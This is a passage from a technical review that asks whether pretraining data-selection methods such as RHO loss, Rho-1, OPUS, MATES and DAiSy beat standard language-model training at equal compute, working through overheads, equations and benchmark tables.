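Selective backprop's held-out loss is about what standard training would reach with the same number of updates, which suggests that the examples it chose were no more useful than random ones. A step of selective backprop takes about 1.7 times as long as a standard step, so in 24 hours it makes as many updates as standard training makes in about 14. Standard training reached a loss of 2.21 after 12 hours and 2.10 after 24, so by interpolation it would end at about 2.18 with a 14-hour budget. Selective backprop also ended at 2.18.

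Kaddour and colleagues tested this by giving every method the same number of updates as a 12-hour standard run on C4 and ignoring the time spent on scoring. In this experiment, RHO loss drew from a pool ten times the batch size, as in the original paper, which explains its 5.3-fold step time. Held-out loss was 2.21 for standard training, 2.23 for selective backprop and 2.19 for RHO loss. The GLUE scores, in the same order, were 77.8, 77.9 and 77.2.

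The overhead explains why the methods fell behind, but they still didn't beat standard training without it. Selective backprop gained nothing per token. RHO loss improved held-out loss by 0.02 but scored about half a point lower on GLUE. At 0.11 per doubling of training, a 0.02 improvement is equivalent to about 13% more training, or a token multiplier $M$ of roughly 1.13. The method needs an $M$ above 5.3 to offset the overhead of a pool of that size.

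Even the main runs favoured RHO loss, since they didn't count the time spent training the holdout model. On C4, that training took 12 hours, which would have used half of the 24-hour budget. Standard training is already 0.11 worse with half the budget than with all of it.

### How far the result reaches

Mindermann and colleagues proposed using spare machines to score candidates in parallel while the main machines train, but they didn't build this. It could shorten training time, because adding machines to ordinary training eventually stops making it faster. It doesn't help at equal compute, because the extra machines count toward the budget. The experiment with free selection, which in effect gave RHO loss unlimited scoring machines, found a gain of 0.02. Hardware that runs forward passes at low precision could cut the compute for scoring a token to about a tenth of the compute for training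 on it. With ten candidates per example, each trained token would still take twice the compute of standard training.

The choice of model is a more serious objection. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, so its loss on a 128-token sequence depends on which few words are hidden. This makes the loss noisier than that of a model that predicts every token, and so a poorer basis for selecting data. At 120 million parameters, the model is also tiny by current standards, though using a larger one wouldn't reduce the share of compute spent on scoring unless a smaller model did the scoring.

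Longer runs might also help selection, because a model that has learned more has more text it can safely skip. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to much longer training. However, their 24-hour model scored 78.3 on GLUE, not far from the 80.9 of the original, fully trained BERT.

Wikipedia and books may have been too clean for RHO loss to show its strength, since its gains on images grew with the amount of noise. But C4 has well-known quality problems, and the experimenters didn't deduplicate it. A difference in the kind of noise seems more likely to matter. A classifier that sees a mislabelled photograph many times can memorise the wrong label, which hurts it on every similar photograph, whereas a language model that reads a garbled page once mostly wastes the compute.

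### Hard examples against a random subset

The original experiments on selective backprop lacked a control that keeps the same number of examples, chosen at random. Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023) added one in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*. They trained image classifiers on four datasets, including the three that Jiang and colleagues used, and fine-tuned BERT on film reviews.

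They also tried to improve on ranking by loss. If a batch contains two near-copies with a high loss, loss ranking tends to keep both. Their method instead looks for a small weighted subset whose average gradient is close to that of the whole batch. With $g_i$ as the gradient of example $i$ and $\bar g$ as the average over the batch, it seeks weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{M_b} w_i\, g_i - \bar g \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } m \text{ non-zero weights},$$

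where $M_b$ is the number of examples scored and $m$ the number kept. Of two near-copies it can keep one and give it double weight. Full gradients would defeat the purpose, so the method uses the gradients of the last layer, which are almost free after a forward pass.

Gradient matching did at least as well as loss ranking, but neither consistently beat the random subset. This held when the learning rate was tuned separately for each method. With 10% wrong labels, loss ranking got much worse. The matched subsets approximated the full gradient more closely than random ones, at least at the start of training, so a better estimate of the gradient didn't lead to a better model.

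The random subset also takes less compute, because it needs no scoring. Keeping the highest-loss half of a batch uses 0.83 of the compute of training on the full batch, while keeping a random half uses 0.5. Much of the original speed-up may therefore have come from doing fewer backward passes, which a shorter run would also achieve. Balles and colleagues didn't test pretraining, but their result fits the experiment that didn't count the compute used for selection, where high loss didn't indicate which data was worth training on.

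Some newer methods use very little compute for scoring. *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026) predicts which sequences will be difficult before it builds each batch, which added less than 1% to training time. It trailed random sampling by 5% at 2,000 steps, then led by 6% to 13% with the same model, optimizer and schedule. A method by Sow and colleagues keeps every example but gives larger weights to those with higher loss, and *DataFlex* (2026) reports that this improves convergence. If these gains hold up, selection overhead would offset very little of them. They are hard to reconcile with what Kaddour and colleagues found when they did not count the compute used for selection. Rerunning the newer methods under that protocol, with several seeds and budgets, would show which result is the exception.

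### Selecting tokens

A sequence's loss is an average over its tokens, and a single web page mixes tokens the model already predicts well with tokens it could learn to predict and tokens that are unpredictable. *Rho-1* therefore selects individual tokens. The paper continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell from high to low on only 26% of these tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

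The method first trains a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text. For mathematics this was half a billion tokens of problems and solutions, some curated by people and some generated by GPT models. During the main run, each token gets an excess loss,

$$L_{\Delta}(x_i) = L_{\text{current}}(x_i) - L_{\text{ref}}(x_i),$$

and only the tokens with the highest excess loss in the batch count towards the training loss. The team kept 60% of tokens for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for a model with 7 billion.

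Rho-1 uses the RHO loss formula with a different second model. In RHO loss, that model is trained on holdout data that resembles the corpus, so the score filters out only data that the main model already knows or cannot learn. Rho-1 trains its reference model on the kind of text the developer wants, so a high score also marks tokens that a model trained on mathematics would predict well. The selected tokens were mostly mathematical.

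The reported gains are large. On nine mathematics benchmarks, TinyLlama averaged 21.6% after ordinary continued pretraining on the 15 billion tokens and 38.1% with token selection. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the averages were 55.8% and 66.2%. When TinyLlama continued on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, selection raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points. All three experiments continue training an existing model, and TinyLlama had already seen most of the 80 billion tokens. A model trained from scratch can skip far fewer tokens without harm, so these gains may not carry over to it.

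### Why a step gets no cheaper

*Rho-1* lists the 15-billion-token run as 9 billion training tokens because it counts only the selected ones, but the model still processes all 15 billion. The forward pass needs every token as context for later ones. In the backward pass, the dropped tokens have no error signal of their own, but the kept tokens used them as context, so the error signal reaches them once the backward pass has gone through one attention layer (where tokens exchange information).

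Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training*, calculated that dropping 40% of tokens makes a TinyLlama training step only 1.2% faster. Dropping tokens reduces backward-pass work in only the last of the model's 22 layers, which shortens the backward pass by $0.4/22$, or 1.8%, and the backward pass takes about two thirds of training time. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also attributes the saving to the final layer alone, and the value of token selection to better learning. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026), which trains small models to predict upcoming tokens for larger ones, abandoned token filtering because it saves so little compute and dropped whole sequences instead.

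Chai and colleagues built a system called Centrifuge to get the saving back. It changes the backward pass so that no error signal flows into the dropped tokens through attention, while the kept tokens still use the full context to compute their gradients. The gradient matrices then contain only the kept tokens, so ordinary matrix routines can process them quickly. Routines for sparse matrices are faster only when over 95% of tokens are dropped. With half the tokens dropped, total training time fell by 18% to 35% on models from 1.1 to 40 billion parameters. The training loss curve matched that of ordinary token filtering, and a TinyLlama trained this way averaged 27.3% on the nine mathematics benchmarks, against 17.8% for standard training.

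### Charging for the reference model

*Rho-1* describes the selection step as adding no overhead to pretraining. But the reference model has as many parameters as the model being trained and must run a forward pass on every token. The timings for Centrifuge also leave out this pass. On TinyLlama, Centrifuge took 60 seconds per million tokens, against 80 for standard training. A forward pass of a same-size reference model would add about 25 seconds, for a total of 85. By the same calculation, Centrifuge would be slower than standard training on seven of the eight models that Chai and colleagues timed, and about 5% faster on the 14-billion-parameter model.

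A developer can also store the reference losses and share them between runs, since the reference model doesn't change. For a single run, the compute used by Rho-1's main experiment can be estimated from its settings. Training the reference model for three epochs on 0.5 billion tokens takes as much compute as ordinary training on 1.5 billion. Scoring 15 billion tokens takes as much as training on 5 billion, and the main run adds 15 billion. The total is equivalent to training on 21.5 billion tokens, or 1.43 times the baseline, not counting the work of collecting and generating the reference text.

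There seems to be no published run in which standard training received that extra 43%, but the experiments suggest how it would have turned out. On six of the mathematics benchmarks, the standard run averaged 21.5% after 15 billion tokens, and another standard run, on a larger mathematical corpus, averaged 24.7% after 52 billion. Rho-1 averaged about 44% on the same six. If three and a half times as many tokens add only three points, another 43% wouldn't close a gap of more than 20 points. So on mathematics benchmarks, Rho-1 very probably beats standard training at equal compute.

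Most of that lead appears to come from the reference text. The team also ran a version without curated data, in which the reference model trained on the same web pages as the main model. The best variant averaged 24.8% on the six benchmarks, a gain of 3.3 points, compared with more than 20 with curated data. Training the reference model took a full 15-billion-token run, so the procedure uses about 2.3 times as much compute as the baseline. Interpolating between the two standard runs gives about 23.7% for that budget, although those runs used different corpora. Without the curated text, token selection therefore performs about as well as standard training at equal compute, unless several runs share the reference model. When the reference model does train on curated text, the main model is indirectly exposed to half a billion tokens of problems and solutions that the standard run lacks. The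 missing comparison is a standard run with those tokens added to its training data.

Some successors remove the reference model. For fine-tuning, *ssToken* (2025) instead combines loss information with signals from the model's own attention. For pretraining, *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) returns to preferring data the model finds hard. It runs each candidate sequence through only the first few layers of the model and makes a rough prediction from there. It keeps the sequences with the highest average loss, or the highest entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It then runs the full model on those sequences and counts only the hardest tokens in the loss.

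The method saves compute by dropping sequences, since masking tokens saves almost nothing. Scoring with only the first quarter of the layers would take about a twelfth of the compute of training. If the method then kept half of the sequences, each trained token would take 1.17 times the compute of standard training, compared with 1.67 times for selective backprop. Bal and colleagues report that GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters reached a target loss with fewer FLOPs than standard training and matched or improved on its held-out perplexity.

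With so little overhead, even a small gain per token would save compute. But standard training might also reach the target loss sooner with a shorter learning-rate schedule, which would shrink the saving. The method also has no counterpart to the subtraction in RHO loss, so nothing in its rule would stop the model from training on a page of gibberish, which has high loss and high entropy throughout training.

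## Do selectors guided by the model's gradients beat standard training?

A high loss shows that the model predicts a passage badly, but not whether learning the passage would help with anything else. Gradient-guided selectors estimate how much one training step on a passage would lower the loss on a target set, then select the passages with the largest estimated effect. This score is better motivated than loss, but it takes more compute.

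### The first-order utility score

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $g_z$ the gradient of the loss on a candidate $z$, and $g_V$ the gradient of the loss $L_V$ on the target set. Training on $z$ alone moves the parameters to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, P g_z,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ stands for whatever the optimizer does to the gradient before applying it. For a small step, the change in a function is roughly its gradient multiplied by the step, so

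$$L_V(\theta') \approx L_V(\theta) - \eta\,\langle P g_z,\; g_V\rangle .$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. The drop in target loss is the utility score:

$$U(z) = \eta\,\langle P g_z,\; g_V\rangle .$$

If the score is positive, the step on $z$ also lowers the target loss. If it is negative, the step raises it.

The factor $P$ can change candidates' scores and their ranking. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Suppose a model has two parameters and the target gradient is (3, 1). Candidate A has gradient (2, 0) and candidate B has (−1, 2). With raw gradients, A scores 6 and B scores −1, so B looks harmful. If AdamW halves the first entry and doubles the second, A scores 3 and B scores 2.5. GREATS, a 2024 selector built for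 fine-tuning, uses raw gradients, while OPUS includes the optimizer's scaling.

Scoring candidates one at a time also misses redundancy. Two near-copies get almost the same score, but once the model has trained on one, the other has less left to teach. Wang and colleagues add a correction from the next term of the expansion. With $u_z = P g_z$ and $B$ as the set of candidates already picked, the score becomes

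$$U(z) \approx \eta\,\langle u_z, g_V\rangle - \eta^2\,\Big\langle u_z,\; H \sum_{j \in B} u_j \Big\rangle,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target loss. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, $H$ would have more than $10^{18}$ entries, so both GREATS and OPUS replace it with the identity matrix. What remains is a penalty for resembling the candidates already in the batch.

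### Scoring without storing the gradients

The larger of the two models that OPUS trained from scratch, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters. Storing a separate gradient for each of 32 candidates would take about 190 gigabytes at four bytes per number. GREATS avoids storing these gradients by using the ghost technique, which relies on the structure of a linear layer.

A linear layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix. In the backward pass, the layer receives an error vector $\delta$, which records how the loss would change with each output. The weight gradient for one token is the outer product $\delta a^\top$, a full matrix made from two short vectors. The inner product of two such gradients therefore splits into two small ones:

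$$\langle \delta_1 a_1^\top,\; \delta_2 a_2^\top \rangle = (\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)\,(a_1 \cdot a_2).$$

The largest weight matrices in GPT-2 XL's transformer layers have 10.24 million entries, but one token's gradient for such a matrix is the outer product of two vectors with only 1,600 and 6,400 entries. The selector can therefore compute the dot product of two tokens' gradients with about 8,000 multiplications instead of 10 million. A sequence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the selector compares two sequences by adding up these dot products over pairs of tokens. It runs the candidates and a few target sequences through the model in a single batch, computes the dot products layer by layer, and discards the vectors as it goes.

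The split no longer works exactly once AdamW has rescaled every entry of the matrix. OPUS instead compresses the rescaled gradient with a method called CountSketch, which gives each entry a random sign and adds it to one of 8,192 buckets. The inner product of two compressed gradients, or sketches, equals that of the full gradients on average, with some noise. OPUS then samples candidates with probability proportional to $\exp(U/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly it favours high scores.

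The ghost technique removes the storage and the separate pass for each candidate, but every scored token still needs a forward and a backward pass. OPUS cuts this work mainly by scoring only the first 512 tokens of each sequence and assuming that they represent the rest.

### Predicting influence with a small model

MATES, also from 2024, measures how a small sample of documents affects the main model and trains another model to predict the effect of the rest, so it doesn't have to run every candidate through the main model.

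In the reported experiments, MATES selects data in stages of 32,000 training steps. At each stage boundary, it copies the current model and optimizer state, takes one training step on a single held-out document, and then measures the loss on the target set. It repeats this for 80,000 documents at the first boundary and 20,000 at each later one. BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, is then trained to predict the measured effect from a document's text. It scores a fresh pool with five times the tokens the next stage needs, and MATES keeps a fifth of those tokens.

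The labels are more faithful than a first-order score because they measure the actual effect of a training step. But the predictions go out of date between boundaries as the main model changes. They also treat each document separately. Group-MATES, a 2025 successor, estimates the value of groups of documents, because a group's value is not the sum of its members' values.

### What one step of selection can gain

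In October 2026, Fan and colleagues worked out how much a gradient-guided selector could gain. Suppose the scores of the candidates at some step follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A random batch lowers the target loss by $\mu$ on average. A batch made of the highest-scoring candidates lowers it by $\mu + c\,\sigma$, so the gain from selection is

$$G = c\,\sigma .$$

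The constant $c$ is the mean of the top part of a standard normal distribution, and it depends only on the share of examples the selector keeps. If the selector keeps half, $c = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$.

Keeping a smaller share raises $c$, but it also means scoring more candidates for every one kept. With $\lambda$ candidates per kept example, $c = \lambda\,\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve and $z$ is the cut-off score, in standard deviations from the mean. The gain per candidate scored is therefore

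$$\frac{c\,\sigma}{\lambda} = \varphi(z)\,\sigma .$$

The bell curve is highest at its centre, $z = 0$, where a cut-off keeps half the candidates. So if every candidate takes a full pass, a selector gains the most per pass at $\lambda = 2$.

This result compares selection with a random batch of the same size. It leaves out the progress the model would have made by training on the discarded candidates. Their gradients exist already, because scoring computed them. Training on all $\lambda$ batches' worth of candidates would lower the target loss by about $\lambda\mu$, so selection does better only if

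$$\mu + c\,\sigma > \lambda\,\mu, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\sigma}{\mu} > \frac{\lambda - 1}{c}.$$

| Share kept | $\lambda$ | $c$ | Gain per candidate, in units of $\sigma$ | Spread $\sigma/\mu$ needed to beat training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 5.1 |

If a selector keeps half of the examples, the standard deviation of their scores before selection must be at least 1.25 times the mean for it to beat standard training. If the scores are normally distributed, this means that at least 21% of randomly drawn text would make the model worse on the target at that step. If the selector discards the computation from scoring and runs the kept examples through the model again, the threshold rises to 2.5, and more than a third of the text would have to be harmful.

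Under the same assumptions, if the gradients are already computed, the best choice is to drop only the candidates with negative scores. At a spread of 1.25, this rule keeps 79% of the candidates and gives about 15% more progress per pass than either training on everything or keeping half.

The theorem ignores terms in $\eta^2$, which matter when the learning rate is high. It also treats the target set as exact, though some of the spread in scores comes from which target documents the selector happened to use. Fan and colleagues checked the theorem on 15 runs and found that the average score of the selected candidates, measured in standard deviations, stayed close to the predicted $c$. This confirms that the scores are roughly normal, but it doesn't show that the loss fell by the predicted amount. Fan and Jaggi, using a similar score, found heavy tails, with the most extreme document accounting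 for about 15% of the variance in a step.

### The test of the theorem

Fan and colleagues then trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on a filtered web corpus, using five optimizers. The target set was 4,096 sequences drawn from five benchmarks, and the selector kept half the candidates. The scores below are the loss on held-out questions from those benchmarks after training on equal numbers of tokens. D-Muon is a variant of Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole rather than entry by entry.

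| Optimizer | 124M, standard | 124M, selected | 720M, standard | 720M, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.361 | 3.241 | 2.995 | 2.891 |
| AdEMAMix | 3.410 | 3.274 | 3.004 | 2.908 |
| Sophia | 3.486 | 3.458 | 3.049 | 3.026 |
| Lion | 3.417 | 3.399 | 3.018 | 3.022 |
| D-Muon | 3.455 | 3.471 | 2.993 | 2.944 |

The gain varies with the optimizer because the optimizer affects how much the candidates' scores differ. Lion, for example, keeps only the sign of each entry in a running average of gradients. A single candidate rarely flips a sign, so all the candidates score nearly the same and the selector has little basis for ranking them. But matching the score to the optimizer isn't always best. In models trained with D-Muon, scoring with AdamW's rescaling selected data better than scoring with D-Muon's own.

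Although both methods trained on the same number of tokens, the runs with selection used more compute because they passed twice as many tokens through the model as they trained on. At equal numbers of tokens processed, standard training had lower loss and higher accuracy with all five optimizers at both sizes. Fan and colleagues conclude that the method saves optimizer steps but not compute.

Their verdict is probably a little harsh. They list one training length per model size, 4.2 billion tokens for the smaller and 14 billion for the larger, so the comparison at equal tokens processed appears to compare a selected run halfway through its learning-rate schedule with a finished standard run. It is hard to say how a selected run with a shorter, complete schedule would do. Selection's gains with AdamW, 0.10 to 0.12, are about as large as the gains from doubling compute in the loss curves discussed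 earlier (0.07 for web text and 0.11 for BERT), but those curves measure loss on general text rather than on benchmark questions. With only one seed per run, selection with AdamW might come out slightly ahead or behind. With Sophia or Lion it would almost certainly lose, since its gains were below 0.03.

### What the OPUS figures count

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that OPUS had an overhead of 4.7% and reduced computation eightfold for GPT-2 XL. If both figures held at equal compute, OPUS would beat standard training by a wide margin.

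The 4.7% is the extra compute per run compared with random selection when both train on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb. It is lower than the published settings suggest. OPUS scores 512 tokens of each 6,144-token sequence, a twelfth, and scores two sequences for every one it keeps. If each scored token takes a full forward and backward pass, scoring uses about 17% of the training compute. Short sequences take somewhat less compute per token, which might lower this to 13%. The same calculation gives about 4% for GPT-2 Large, where sequences have 24,576 tokens.

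The overhead also seems to exclude building the target set. OPUS does this by embedding the pretraining documents and retrieving 30 million tokens that resemble the benchmarks. The candidate pool holds 3 trillion tokens, 100 times as many as the model trains on. If OPUS embedded the whole pool, and embedding a token took 1% of the compute of training on it, this step would use as much compute as the entire training run. Sharing the embeddings across several runs would reduce the compute per run.

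Wang and colleagues read the eightfold saving from a plot of accuracy against training tokens, so it excludes the compute used for selection. They also describe their comparisons as compute-matched, meaning that every method trains on 30 billion tokens.

The size of the token multiplier depends heavily on one benchmark. With the Muon optimizer, GPT-2 XL averaged 41.75% over ten benchmarks with OPUS and 40.29% with random selection. Most of this lead comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a set of pronoun puzzles, where OPUS scored 48.08% and random selection 36.54%. Each puzzle has two possible answers, so both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing.

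Without WSC, OPUS averages 41.05% and random selection averages 40.71%. Random selection with twice the tokens averages 41.61%. Interpolating between the two random-selection results gives OPUS a token multiplier of roughly 1.3, meaning random selection would need about 30% more tokens to match it. The same calculation gives about 1.6 with AdamW on the same model.

Other results are more favourable but harder to interpret. On GPT-2 Large with AdamW, the benchmark average was 2.1 points higher with OPUS than with random selection, while doubling the random tokens added only 0.3. An average that barely changes when training doubles is a poor measure of how much training a method saves. On FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier has rated educational, GPT-2 XL with OPUS needed 17 billion tokens to match the validation loss of a random run on 60 billion. However, OPUS selected from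 documents rated 3, while the random run drew from documents rated 4 or 5. Wang and colleagues present this as a handicap for OPUS, but if the validation text mirrors the corpus, about 60% of it is rated 3, and training on documents rated 3 would be an advantage.

The experiments also raise doubts about how much the gradient contributes. On GPT-2 XL, the average perplexity on held-out text from ten domains was 3.37 for random selection, 3.26 for OPUS and 3.28 for a baseline that keeps the highest-loss sequences. A version of OPUS that always picks the top-scoring half averaged 40.49% on the benchmarks, only 0.2 points above random selection. GREATS, which also ranks by gradients but ignores the optimizer, did worse than random selection in three of the four FineWeb comparisons.

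### What the MATES figures count

In MATES runs of 25 billion tokens, selection used 21.7% of all FLOPs for a model with 410 million parameters and 11.5% for a model with a billion, according to figures relayed by Luo and colleagues. At a billion parameters, MATES matched the performance of the random run with 43.3% as many FLOPs, including those used for selection. That is a net compute multiplier of 2.3, the strongest equal-compute result claimed for any gradient-guided method here.

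The share falls because probing documents takes more compute as the main model grows, but running BERT does not. In Fan and Jaggi's timings at 124M, the first boundary took 9.0 GPU-hours with 80,000 probes, and later ones took 4.7 each with 20,000. If the probes account for the difference, 20,000 of them take about 1.4 GPU-hours, which leaves about 3.3 for training BERT and scoring the pool.

Selection used 28% as much compute as training at 410M parameters and 13% as much at a billion. If the BERT part were the only compute selection needed, the share would have fallen from 28% to 11%, close to the reported 13%. Selection compute therefore seems mostly fixed as the model grows. Extrapolating to 124M parameters gives an overhead of 85% to 90%.

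### The measurement at 124 million parameters

Fan and Jaggi tested OPUS and MATES in November 2026 on a 124M model, using FineWeb as the corpus, the five-benchmark target described above, and one seed per run. Their paper proposes a rival selector, DAiSy, so they had no particular reason to get the best out of either method, although they followed the published default settings.

| Method | Compute relative to standard training | GPU-hours for 33.6 billion tokens | Loss after all tokens | Loss at 28.8 GPU-hours |
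|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.00 | 28.8 | 3.521 | 3.519 |
| MATES | 2.3 to 2.7 | 66.5 to 76.8 | 3.435 | 3.573 |
| OPUS, choosing sequences | 4.4 | about 125 | run stopped early | not given |
| OPUS, choosing documents | 7.3 | about 209 | run stopped early | 3.625 |

Fan and Jaggi report two figures for standard training, 3.521 and 3.519. The two figures for MATES depend on whether selection began at step 32,000 or step 2,500.

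At matched tokens, MATES outperformed standard training by 0.086, but accuracy over eight benchmarks rose only from 43.2% to 43.6%. At equal GPU-hours, both methods did worse than standard training.

Those losses come from unfinished runs, though, and both models would have done better if their learning-rate schedules had ended at that budget. MATES's learning rate was still at 68% of its peak.

The timing of the reading also put MATES at a disadvantage. Three rounds of selection took 17.9 of its 28.8 GPU-hours. The third round took 4.6 GPU-hours and picked the text for steps 96,000 to 128,000, but the reading came about 2,000 steps into that stage, when MATES had trained on only about a twentieth of that text.

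MATES was behind by only 0.054, and its loss fell by another 0.138 over the rest of the run, partly from more training and partly from the decaying learning rate. A MATES run planned for 28.8 GPU-hours could plausibly have beaten the 124M standard model. OPUS was behind by about twice as much, 0.106, after only 5 billion tokens.

### Would a larger standard model have done better?

Standard training could also have used the budget better with a larger model, because the 124M model was small for so many tokens. Fan and Jaggi's 720M model, with standard training on the same 33.6 billion tokens, took 116.6 GPU-hours and ended at a loss of 3.255.

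Interpolating between these two standard runs on a logarithmic scale of compute suggests that a standard model of intermediate size would reach MATES's final loss of 3.435 after about 45 GPU-hours. MATES took between 66.5 and 76.8, so its net compute multiplier was about 0.6 to 0.7. Both endpoints are finished runs, so the schedule problem does not affect this comparison. The interpolation assumes a smooth curve between only two models, but the true figure would have to be about 50% higher than the estimate to reverse the result.

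OPUS does worse on the same test. The version that chooses documents would take 209 GPU-hours to finish the 124M run, nearly twice as many as the 720M standard model took. It would need a final loss well below 3.255 to justify that compute. DAiSy, which estimates the same kind of score but keeps one in four candidates, ended at 3.299 with the 124M model. In this implementation, at this size, OPUS has almost no chance of beating standard training.

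The result for MATES at 124M parameters does not carry over to larger models. Fan and Jaggi measured selection at about 1.25 times the compute of training, while extrapolating from the developers' own figures gave 0.85 to 0.9 at that size. This gap is modest, given that the two estimates use different units (GPU-hours and FLOPs) and different code. Model size explains most of the difference between Fan and Jaggi's measurement and the 11.5% share at a billion parameters. BERT, which does the selecting, has nearly as many parameters as the 124M model, which is about the least favourable setting for MATES. The claimed multiplier of 2.3 at a billion parameters is therefore compatible with a loss at 124M, though it still rests on the developers' own experiments.

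### Why OPUS costs 4.7% or several times as much

Model size explains much less for OPUS. It scores data with the model being trained, so scoring FLOPs grow in proportion to training FLOPs.

Sequence length explains some of the gap. Fan and Jaggi used sequences of 2,048 tokens, so scoring 512 tokens covers a quarter of each one, compared with a twelfth of GPT-2 XL's longer sequences. With two candidates per kept sequence, scoring adds 50% to compute, compared with 17% for GPT-2 XL. But the step took 4.35 times as long as a standard one, an increase of 335%.

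A standard step took 0.10 seconds and an OPUS step on sequences took 0.44. Scoring a quarter of the tokens should account for 0.05 seconds of the difference, which leaves about 0.29 seconds for other work, such as the hooks on each layer, the sketches and the communication between processors. Even on the generous assumption that this remainder does not grow with the model, an OPUS step with this code would take 2.2 times as long as a standard step on the 720M model, where a standard step takes 0.41 seconds. That is an overhead of about 120%, far above 4.7%.

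The rest of the gap must come from the implementation. Fan and Jaggi's version, at 4.35 times, is closer to the naive version that OPUS was designed to improve on, which slowed training more than 3.5-fold, than to the finished method. Fan and Jaggi may have missed important optimizations, or the 4.7% figure may depend on settings that do not transfer to shorter sequences. Their measurement is useful to a developer who has to build the system from the published description, but it does not show that the 4.7% figure is wrong.

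Whether OPUS beats standard training depends on its compute overhead, because its gain per token is modest. The GPT-2 XL runs without WSC give an estimated token multiplier of 1.3 to 1.6. At that multiplier, OPUS would beat standard training with an overhead of 4.7%, and probably with 17% too. It would clearly lose at the 4.35 times that Fan and Jaggi measured, and it would also lose if a single run had to cover all the compute for embedding a 3-trillion-token pool.

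## Can a learned selector be cheap enough to win during training?

OPUS and MATES use much of their extra compute on text the model never trains on. OPUS runs candidates through the main model, and MATES runs them through BERT. Fan and Jaggi designed DAiSy to do neither. It predicts each document's gradient score from an embedding computed before training and corrects its predictions using documents the model is training on anyway.

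### How DAiSy works

Before training, an encoder turns every document $x$ in the corpus into a list of 768 numbers, $\phi(x)$, which never changes afterwards. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Read documents from the corpus until the window of candidates holds $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a batch.
2. Score each candidate with a dot product, $s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$ plus a constant, where $w$ is a list of 768 weights.
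3. Train on the highest-scoring documents with an ordinary forward and backward pass.
4. On every fourth step, use that backward pass to calculate the exact utility of each document in the batch.
5. Refit $w$ to predict those utilities.

Step 4 takes little compute because training has already done most of the work. Let $V$ be the target gradient after the optimizer's rescaling. For a linear layer with input $a$ and error vector $\delta$ at each token, the layer's contribution to the utility of a document with $|x|$ tokens is

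$$y(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{\text{tokens}} \delta^\top V a .$$

Summed over layers, this is the first-order utility score that gradient-guided selectors use, up to a factor of the learning rate. Training already computes $a$ and $\delta$, so the only extra work is multiplying by $V$. This adds a third to the compute for the layers inside the transformer blocks and nothing for the output layer or the attention products, so a labelled step takes 20% more FLOPs. Labelling one step in four reduces the average overhead to the 5.0% given earlier, and refreshing $V$ every 200 steps adds the other 0.6%, for a total of about 5.6%.

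The scorer doesn't fit the raw utilities, because a few extreme documents would dominate the fit. If a document ranks $k$-th from the bottom among the $n$ in its batch, its label is

$$r = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{k - \tfrac12}{n}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile into the matching point on a bell curve. The scorer then solves a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

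$$w = (A + pI)^{-1} b, \qquad A \leftarrow \gamma A + \sum_x \phi(x)\phi(x)^\top, \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + \sum_x r(x)\,\phi(x).$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, a label loses half its weight after about 690 labelled steps, or 2,800 training steps. That is about 1% of the 256,000 steps in the 124M run, so the scorer can adapt as the data most useful to the model changes.

Rejected documents never pass through the main model, because scoring takes only a document's embedding and the labels come only from documents in the training batch. The drawback is that the scorer gets no feedback on what it rejects. If it underrates a kind of document, few of those documents will reach a batch, where their labels could correct the mistake.

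A linear function of a general-purpose embedding may also approximate a gradient poorly. In fine-tuning experiments, *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) found that existing embeddings did not approximate gradients well enough and built its own. DAiSy needs less accurate embeddings because it only has to rank documents roughly correctly.

### What it gains for its compute

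Fan and Jaggi tested DAiSy at 124 million and 720 million parameters, with the same 33.6 billion tokens, five-benchmark target and single seed as in their tests of other selectors. The loss below is again measured on held-out questions from those benchmarks. Accuracy is averaged over the five benchmarks and three outside the target set. The similarity baseline ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the target set's average embedding, and these scores never change.

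| Method | Loss, 124M | Accuracy, 124M | GPU-hours, 124M | Loss, 720M | Accuracy, 720M | GPU-hours, 720M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.521 | 43.2% | 28.8 | 3.255 | 49.0% | 116.6 |
| Similarity, λ = 4 | 3.321 | 45.1% | 32.8 | 3.075 | 51.6% | 120.2 |
| DAiSy, λ = 4 | 3.299 | 45.2% | 33.7 | 3.040 | 52.4% | 123.5 |
| Similarity, λ = 16 | 3.194 | 45.6% | 35.5 | 2.961 | 52.4% | 121.9 |
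| DAiSy, λ = 16 | 3.160 | 46.9% | 34.4 | 2.935 | 53.8% | 129.2 |
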